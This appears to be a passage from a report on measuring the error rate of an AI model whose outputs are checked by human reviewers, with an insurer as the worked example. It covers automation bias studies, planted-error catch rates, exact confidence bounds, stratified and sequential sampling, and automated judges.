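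AI could realistically outperform human experts. Moosavi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Human Validation of Artificial Intelligence Interventions in Cardiology*, found that 44 of 64 studies reported definite clinical or operational improvements over human experts. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87%, against 75% for physicians using their usual resources.

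*Detection of protozoan and helminth parasites in concentrated wet mounts of stool* describes an AI system that reported parasites in 103 scans where the original examination had not found them. Re-examination confirmed at least one of these parasites in 84 of the scans, and the number of known positive findings rose from 265 to 477. Counting the AI's extra findings as errors would have penalised it mostly for correct findings. However, the study's final agreement of 98.9% leaves out any parasites that both the AI and the original examiners missed.

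Later outcomes can sometimes settle a dispute. For example, a successful appeal is evidence that the insurer wrongly refused a claim. But some people never appeal, and appeals rarely reveal wrongful payments, so appeals give an incomplete and unrepresentative set of answers.

For the remaining disputes, the insurer could use a panel of three or more experts who see the whole file and both answers in random order, without knowing which is the model's. The panel should be free to reject both. Combining several judgements reduces the effect of any one person's mistakes. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions on five scales. On four of them, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, but the average rating of eight to ten experts had a reliability of roughly 0.79 to 0.84. On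 the fifth, even the average reached only 0.30. A larger panel also cannot settle a conflict over values like the one among the psychiatrists.

Giving reviewers better information may also reduce disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of language models' answers to health questions and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient reviewers would have done little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Completing the file before the panel meets is therefore worthwhile, although these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

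The panel will not resolve every case, and the insurer should not drop the unresolved ones or force a verdict on them. It can calculate the error rate twice, once counting them as errors and once as correct, much as the FDA suggests for unclear test results. Suppose the panel finds six clear serious errors in 2,000 drafts and cannot agree on another eight drafts. The measured error rate is then between 0.3% and 0.7%, before allowing for sampling error. The insurer's threshold is 0.5%, so whether the model appears to meet it depends on the eight disputed cases. If most of them depend on the same unclear policy term, the insurer could have people keep deciding claims that involve that term.

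## How many errors reviewers miss

A panel can settle a dispute about an error only after someone notices it, and reviewers miss many errors even in work written by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which journal reviewers read manuscripts with known major errors. In one trial, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten errors, and 68% of them overlooked a mismatch between the paper's findings and what it concluded. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors.

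Automation bias adds to this problem because a wrong AI suggestion can lead people to make mistakes they would not have made alone. Researchers measure it by giving some people suggestions known to be wrong and comparing their answers with those of people who saw correct suggestions or none.

### The mammography experiment

In an experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results, which differed by experience:

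| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably never reach a clinic. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but radiologists might be less alert to them. An AI tool can also mislead its users in the cases it gets wrong and still improve results overall. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

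### Experiments with language models

The experiment closest to an insurer's work involved 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers had set at between 53% and 100%. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

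| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Only four questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough. The researchers also asked caseworkers not to look anything up, but a reviewer at work could consult the rules. Across the whole test, the suggestions still raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%.

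The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. An organisation will therefore learn little about a system by asking reviewers whether they trust it.

Training in AI did not prevent physicians in Pakistan from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This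 group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group, and its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

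A reviewer may also notice the right facts and still accept the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong risk estimates significantly reduced the accuracy of the trainees' decisions about what to do next, but not their accuracy in categorising breast images. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A claims handler could similarly identify the right policy term and then approve an amount that contradicts it.

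Some studies of AI that reads medical images are more reassuring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. When the AI made this error, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases, although this result is based on just 30 readings.

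*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, found that AI help improved pathologists' diagnoses more often than it worsened them. However, only 120 of the 5,264 displayed predictions (2.3%) were wrong, so an average over all the cases reflects how pathologists use correct predictions more than how many wrong ones they catch.

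*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models have used written cases. Real reviewers could be more careful than study participants because they have colleagues to ask and a professional licence to protect, or less careful because they have long queues and months of routine work.

### Why reviewers miss errors

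Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. If a model makes a serious error in 0.5% of drafts, a reviewer reads an average of 200 drafts to find one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, people must be paid sharply more to keep checking consistently. Reviewers' expectations may matter too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers of financial drafts looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when told that 3% of drafts contained errors than when they knew the true rate of 30%. People may respond differently, but managers should be wary of telling reviewers how good the model is.

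Human review can work well where errors are common. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Fluent text can also hide errors, especially omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer has to repeat the research to find a controlling case that a draft leaves out.

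Lack of time makes this worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can become "ceremonial".

The evidence that reviewers get into the habit of approving outputs is weaker. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often were slightly more likely to agree again, but agreement did not rise significantly over the 45 questions. However, the questions took only about half an hour, which may be too short for a habit to form.

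Each cause can leave signs in a pilot's records, but each sign also has a harmless explanation:

| Cause | Possible sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | Reviewers approve nearly everything | The model is good |
| The text is fluent | Reviewers correct spelling and layout but hardly ever add missing facts | The drafts are complete |
| Time is short | Reviewers approve drafts faster than anyone could read them, especially when the queue is long | They are checking only the parts that matter |
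| Approving becomes a habit | Review times fall each week for drafts of similar length and difficulty | Reviewers have learned where to look |

A 600-word letter takes more than two minutes to read, so someone who approves it after 20 seconds has not read it all. A drop in review times is harder to interpret. In the caseworker experiment, caseworkers got faster both with and without the chatbot, and those using it became slightly more accurate.

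Differences between reviewers can help show where to look for missed errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft notes. They left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of a note that each physician edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low share could mean that the physician reviewed carelessly or had simple cases.

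### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, contained fake citations and a made-up quotation from a court, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*.

In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance on September 2, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking outputs against source materials. Deloitte said staff reviewed the AI's output before using it and corrected some errors but missed others.

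Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) says Christopher Rudge, an academic outside Deloitte, identified the errors. On August 22, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four of the cited works. Deloitte then rechecked the report and found more mistakes. The department published a corrected version on September 26, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the A$439,000 contract.

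In an apology to the employment department on October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". It is unclear from the two letters whether reviewers checked the citations and missed the errors or nobody checked them properly. A log of who had opened each cited source would have settled the question.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

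An organisation can measure its catch rate by adding outputs with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers flag. If the insurer plants 50 errors and reviewers flag 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI checkers. The best checker found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. An insurer that planted only false statements could therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should copy mistakes its model made in earlier tests, such as leaving out a policy exclusion, and have a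 second expert confirm that each planted error is serious.

The number of planted errors also matters, because reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert. If 1% of drafts contain real errors and the insurer plants errors in another 5%, reviewers will see six times as many errors as usual. Planting errors in only 1% would disturb the work less, but the insurer would need about 5,000 drafts, or six and a half weeks of claims, to plant 50 errors.

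The main practical danger is that a planted error takes effect. The insurer should use copies of closed claims, so that no claimant is waiting for the answer, and the software should block these drafts from release whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted errors and check that none has been released. The insurer must exclude the planted drafts from the model's error rate and from any data used to improve the model. A hospital should use separate test records and never alter a real patient's.

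Planting errors also means deceiving staff. The insurer can reduce the harm by telling reviewers before the pilot that the queue will contain test cases, without identifying them, and by explaining how it will use the results. Using the results to discipline individuals would be unpopular and unwise, because reviewers who fear punishment may flag every draft that looks slightly doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms.

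### Correcting the measured error rate

To estimate the true error rate, the insurer also needs to know how often reviewers flag sound drafts. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that they correctly accept. The share of all drafts that they flag is

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the catch rate. The first part is the errors they catch and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

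true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers flag 2% of drafts, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. Then

true rate = (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.4%.

This means that about 14 of every 1,000 drafts contain real errors. Reviewers catch ten of these and miss four. They also flag about ten of the 986 sound drafts, for a total of about 20 flags.

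When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on specificity. If reviewers flag the same 2% of outputs, the estimate is 2.9% at a specificity of 100% and zero at 98%, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag. At 97% the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that at least one input is wrong.

Few organisations can measure specificity to within a percentage point, so it is safer to have a second expert check every flag. If the expert confirms ten of the 20 flags, the confirmed rate is 1%, and the insurer can divide that by the catch rate to estimate a true error rate of about 1.4% (1% ÷ 0.70). Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the true rate could be from 1.2% to 1.8%, and the limited number of drafts checked adds further uncertainty.

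A tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, does not give its specificity. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. The tool found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In another set of papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, a precision of 83%. Like the share of heart disease warnings that are correct, precision changes with how common the problem is.

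The correction also assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. If they catch most wrong amounts but few omissions, the insurer should calculate a separate rate for each type of error.

### What helps reviewers catch more

Answering before seeing the AI's output only partly protects reviewers from accepting its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But they kept the right answer in only 31 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

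The source links seem to have both helped and misled physicians. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they thought a source supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers did not randomly assign the links, so the answers that seemed well supported may also have been more persuasive in other ways. Reviewers who open a source should still check whether it settles the case in front of them, because a real source on the right subject can accompany a wrong answer.

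Explaining an AI's output to reviewers does not reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw visual explanations of it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people on choosing the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with an "evaluative" display, which sets out evidence on the options, than with a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. An insurer could try this by having its model list the facts for and against paying a claim.

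*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that short training for journal reviewers led to only modest improvements, and that measures aimed at reviewers in general had a small effect on the quality of reviews. A checklist of everything a refusal letter must contain could help reviewers spot omissions, but it is much less certain that checklists help them catch more of the errors in AI drafts.

AI checkers can supplement human review. Litvak's results suggest that combining different systems helps, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

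There is little direct evidence on rotation and workload limits. One argument for rotation comes from a before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall, but the result is a reason to have reviewers regularly decide some cases without AI. The insurer could test workload limits by randomly giving some reviewers 20 drafts a day and others 40, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

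## How many outputs to check

The number of outputs an organisation needs to check depends mainly on how low an error rate it wants to show and how confident it wants to be. The total number of outputs hardly matters, because a random sample of 600 claims is almost as informative about four million claims as about 40,000. The simplest calculation assumes that the organisation picks outputs at random and that reviewers notice every error.

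### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers check 250 outputs, a number used in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of its outputs would produce 250 without one about 8% of the time.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

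upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If reviewers check 250 outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. For n outputs with no errors, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the chance of finding no errors at an error rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

| Outputs checked, all clean | Highest error rate still compatible with the sample |
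|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had caused no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule when trials find no cases of a particular side effect.

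The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 12 of the 250 outputs concern injury claims, finding no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to 22% on those claims.

An organisation that wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller value, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests. Using 0.01 gives 99% confidence, and 250 clean outputs then give a bound of 1.8%.

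Finding no errors is also less reassuring if reviewers miss some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the bound for 250 outputs rises from 1.2% to about 1.7% (1.2% ÷ 0.7). If they catch 56%, the low end of the range consistent with the test of 50 planted errors, it rises to 2.1%.

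### A sample size for the insurer

The insurer's acceptance threshold is 0.5%, so the smallest sample that could satisfy it is 598 outputs with no serious errors. A model with an error rate of exactly 0.5% would pass this test 5% of the time.

The test can also fail a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of what the insurer allows, has only about a 55% chance of producing 598 outputs without an error. The insurer can make rejecting a good model less likely by checking more outputs and allowing a few errors. In each row of the table, a model with an error rate of 0.5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

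| Serious errors allowed | Outputs to check | Chance that a model with a 0.1% error rate passes | Expert time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% | 150 hours |
| 1 | 947 | 76% | 237 hours |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% | 315 hours |
| 3 | 1,549 | 93% | 387 hours |

Allowing two errors in about 1,260 outputs is a reasonable compromise. Reviewing that many outputs takes about 315 hours, or roughly two months of one expert's time, and twice that if two experts review every output. The insurer could draw the sample by picking one in eight claims at random over three months.

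A model that fails this test may still meet the threshold. If its true error rate is 0.2%, it has only a 54% chance of passing, and at 0.3% the chance is 27%. To give a model with a 0.2% error rate an 80% chance of passing, the insurer would need to check about 2,370 outputs and allow six errors, which would take nearly 600 hours. The insurer should therefore estimate the model's error rate from tests on past cases before choosing a sample size. If the model is probably close to the threshold, improving it may cost less than showing that it meets the threshold.

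The insurer has to check more outputs if reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers notice 70% of serious errors, a true rate of 0.5% will look like 0.35%, so the insurer has to show that the rate of errors found is below 0.35%. With two errors allowed, the insurer has to check about 1,800 outputs, which takes about 450 hours.

### Exact and Wilson intervals

When reviewers find errors, the insurer needs a more general method to calculate the bound, called the exact or Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the highest error rate at which a sample of that size would still contain that many errors or fewer 5% of the time. For two errors in 1,260 outputs, it is 0.50%. With no errors, the method reduces to the formula above.

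Many spreadsheets use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this formula can be badly wrong in small tests of language models. If a sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model certainly never errs. For two errors in 1,260 outputs, it gives an upper bound of 0.34%, well below the exact bound.

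Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works much better with small samples, and consider the exact interval needlessly wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail scores, based on simulations with samples of 15 to 100.

For the insurer's decision, however, the exact method is safer because the insurer set a limit of 5% on its false-pass rate. The Wilson method would let it stop after 539 error-free outputs, and a model with an error rate of 0.5% would pass that check 6.7% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues simulated accuracy rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were as extreme as the insurer's. The Wilson interval is fine for describing results in a report.

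Software can also cause confusion by giving a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. For 250 clean outputs, the upper limit of the exact two-sided interval is 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for the one-sided interval. The insurer should write down which interval it will use.

### Checking more of the risky cases

To draw a stratified sample, an organisation divides outputs into categories, or strata, and samples randomly from each. It can then check more outputs from the categories where it expects errors or where errors would do most harm.

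Of the insurer's 40,000 claims, 2,000 involve an injury. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include only about 75 of these. The insurer could instead check 500 injury claims and 1,000 others, with results such as these:

| Category | Share of all claims | Outputs checked | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims | 5% | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Other claims | 95% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

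Reviewers found 32 errors in 1,500 outputs, or 2.1%, but this overstates the overall error rate because a third of the sample came from a category that makes up a twentieth of the claims. Reweighting corrects this by giving each category its true share:

(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 0.2%) = 0.49%.

The insurer now knows that the error rate on injury claims is probably between 4% and 8%, which is high enough to justify keeping people in charge of those claims. It knows less about the overall rate, because two errors in 1,000 are compatible with a rate of up to 0.63% on the other claims, so the total could be well above 0.5%. Oversampling a risky category takes expert time away from the ordinary cases, which often account for most of the remaining uncertainty about the overall rate.

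*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives an example from machine translation of Buddhist texts. The researchers oversampled passages that a screening method had ranked as risky. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 passages sampled. After reweighting to correct for the oversampling, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%. The 500 passages ranked riskiest contained about 140 of the 207 major errors, so a team that checked only those passages would have missed about 67.

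Organisations can also vary the chance of selection within a category. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends this because simple random samples give imprecise estimates when defects are rare. Each sampled output then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An error in a claim that had a one-in-100 chance counts as 100 errors, so a single error in a category sampled at a low rate can change the estimate substantially. Reweighting cannot correct for a category that had no chance of selection.

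### Errors with a shared cause

When errors share a cause, such as a misread policy wording, the insurer learns less from checking claims in groups. For example, reviewers could save time by reading 126 randomly chosen wordings and checking ten claims under each. But if the AI handled the first claim under a wording correctly, it probably handled the other nine correctly too, so these 1,260 claims provide less information than 1,260 drawn separately.

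The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of outputs checked in each group, or cluster, and r is the correlation within clusters. If r is 0, errors fall independently and nothing is lost. If r is 1, the outputs in a cluster are either all right or all wrong, and checking ten is no better than checking one.

With ten claims per wording and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,260 claims then give as much information as about 660 independent ones (1,260 ÷ 1.9). To make up for this, the insurer would have to check about 2,400 claims, which would take 600 hours and more than cancel any saving in reading time.

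The better solution is to spread the sample so that the insurer checks only one claim under each wording, which makes both m and the design effect equal to 1. Measuring the correlation and adjusting for it afterwards is harder, because a sample with no errors can't show whether errors cluster. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual adjustment still gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce.

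Drawing claims separately at random makes the estimate reliable for the period the sample covers, but not as a forecast. If the model misreads a flood exclusion and the pilot runs through a dry spring, even a random sample may contain no flood claims. The next wet winter could then bring hundreds of identical errors. The insurer should spread the pilot across seasons if it can, and test the model on past claims that involve rarely used clauses.

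### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose the insurer plans to check 598 outputs and finds one error. The project team extends the check to 947 outputs, where one error is allowed, instead of failing the model. If it finds a second error, it continues to 1,258, and after a third, to 1,549.

Each of these tests, used alone, gives a model with an error rate of 0.5% a 5% chance of passing. With all four tests, the model will pass at least one about 11% of the time. If the team could keep checking indefinitely and stop whenever the bound fell below 0.5%, the model would be certain to pass eventually. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains in discussing how to monitor automated risk decisions.

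The simplest protection is to fix the sample size and look at the result once. This can be wasteful, since the first 50 outputs may be enough to show that a model is terrible. The insurer can always stop early to *fail* a model, because stopping then cannot cause a false pass.

If the insurer also wants to pass a good model early, it could divide the 5% among its planned looks. With four looks at 1.25% each, it would need 875 clean outputs instead of 598 to pass the model at the first look. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on adaptive experiments, notes that an even split makes the test too strict, especially with many looks.

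A sequential test allows a look after every output. The insurer would keep a running score that starts at 1:

- For each clean output, it multiplies the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.995, or about 1.004.
- For each serious error, it multiplies the score by 0.001 ÷ 0.005, or 0.2.
- The model passes if the score ever reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at an error rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.5% or higher, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the insurer checks it.

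Under this rule the model passes after 747 outputs with no errors. One error raises the number required to 1,149, and two errors raise it to 1,551. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass after about 1,250 outputs on average, close to the fixed sample of 1,260, but it would have a 47% chance of finishing at 747. The insurer should still set a maximum number of outputs, so that the pilot for a borderline model does not run for years.

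Some sequential methods are poorly suited to rare errors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for intervals that remain valid when results are checked repeatedly, but with it the insurer would need more than 600,000 error-free outputs to show an error rate below 0.5%. A tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) would still require about 130,000, or more than three years of claims. Both formulas have to work for any error rate between 0% and 100%, so they don't take into account that results vary much less when errors are rare.

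### Adding an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. It can check all 40,000 claims for less than experts would charge to check a few hundred, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on a large set of outputs with experts' verdicts on a small one:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − experts' rate on the small set).

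The part in brackets is the judge's bias, measured on outputs that both the judge and the experts have checked. Say the judge checks 10,000 drafts and flags 200, or 2.0%. The judge and the experts then separately check another 1,000 drafts. The judge flags 18 (1.8%) and the experts find five serious errors (0.5%), so the judge overstates the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. The estimated error rate is 2.0% − 1.3% = 0.7%.

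*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The judge's rate is the same in both sets on average, so it cancels out and leaves the experts' rate. This is true however bad the judge is, as long as the drafts sent to the experts are a random sample of all the drafts. If the experts receive only easy claims, or only claims that the judge has flagged, the measured bias will not apply to the rest.

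The judge must also be developed without the experts' sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the same data are used both to train the predictions and to correct them. The insurer would make this mistake if it rewrote the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the experts on those 1,000 drafts. The method also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it does not account for errors they miss.

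#### Why rare errors limit the gain

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose that four of the judge's 18 flags were right, 14 were false alarms, and the judge missed one error. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is about 0.41 percentage points. It is 0.22 points for an estimate based on the experts' verdicts alone. Adding 10,000 automated verdicts makes the estimate less precise because the false alarms outnumber the real errors and add noise.

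A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimated error rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.54% and a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts are then worth about 190 extra expert checks.

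The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is only 0.17. Arawjo regards a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 as too poor to use, and finds that one with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplies the effective number of expert labels by about 1.5.

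Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. This is a serious obstacle for any organisation with a good model. The insurer's model is right about 99.5% of the time, whereas the judge agreed with the experts on 98.5% of drafts. Even a higher agreement rate wouldn't show that a judge is useful, since one that never flagged anything would agree with the experts about 99.5% of the time but catch no errors.

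*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the insurer's question more directly. The method calculates how often the judge would flag outputs if the true error rate were exactly at the threshold, then subtracts a margin because the judge's own error rates are uncertain. In the example, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 1.1% of drafts. But the judge wrongly flags 1.4% of sound drafts, so even a perfect model would probably fail. The method is more useful at higher thresholds, such as the 25% in one of the paper's main comparisons.

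*Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose the cases people should label, reports a similar problem on one dataset of rare events, where its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have. For the decision on the 0.5% threshold, the insurer should therefore rely on the exact bound from its experts' random sample.

The judge can still help find errors. The insurer could treat the drafts the judge flags as a risky category, have experts check all of them and a random sample of many hundreds of the rest, and reweight the results.

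### How far automated judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. This may be good enough to compare two drafts of a prompt, but it is far below the agreement the insurer would need to measure an error rate of 0.5%.

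The figures also depend heavily on how agreement is measured. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another study reported 80% agreement but a kappa of just 0.59. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports perfect agreement between the judge and clinicians on whether medical case reports contained invented content, but both had passed all 30 reports, so the comparison could not show whether the judge would catch an error.

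When judges and experts disagree, the judges may be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the stricter of the independent clinicians accepted 52% of 50 answers as suitably cautious. Four judges from different companies each accepted between 14 and 32 percentage points more. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they erred in the same direction. The gap between the judges and the most lenient clinician was smaller.

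There is less evidence from law. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of how well models draft appeal judgments, compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.45 for the one yes-or-no style category. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but many researchers would call it moderate.

A judge can have low agreement with experts because the experts disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. An organisation should measure how often two of its own experts agree before it concludes that a judge is unreliable.

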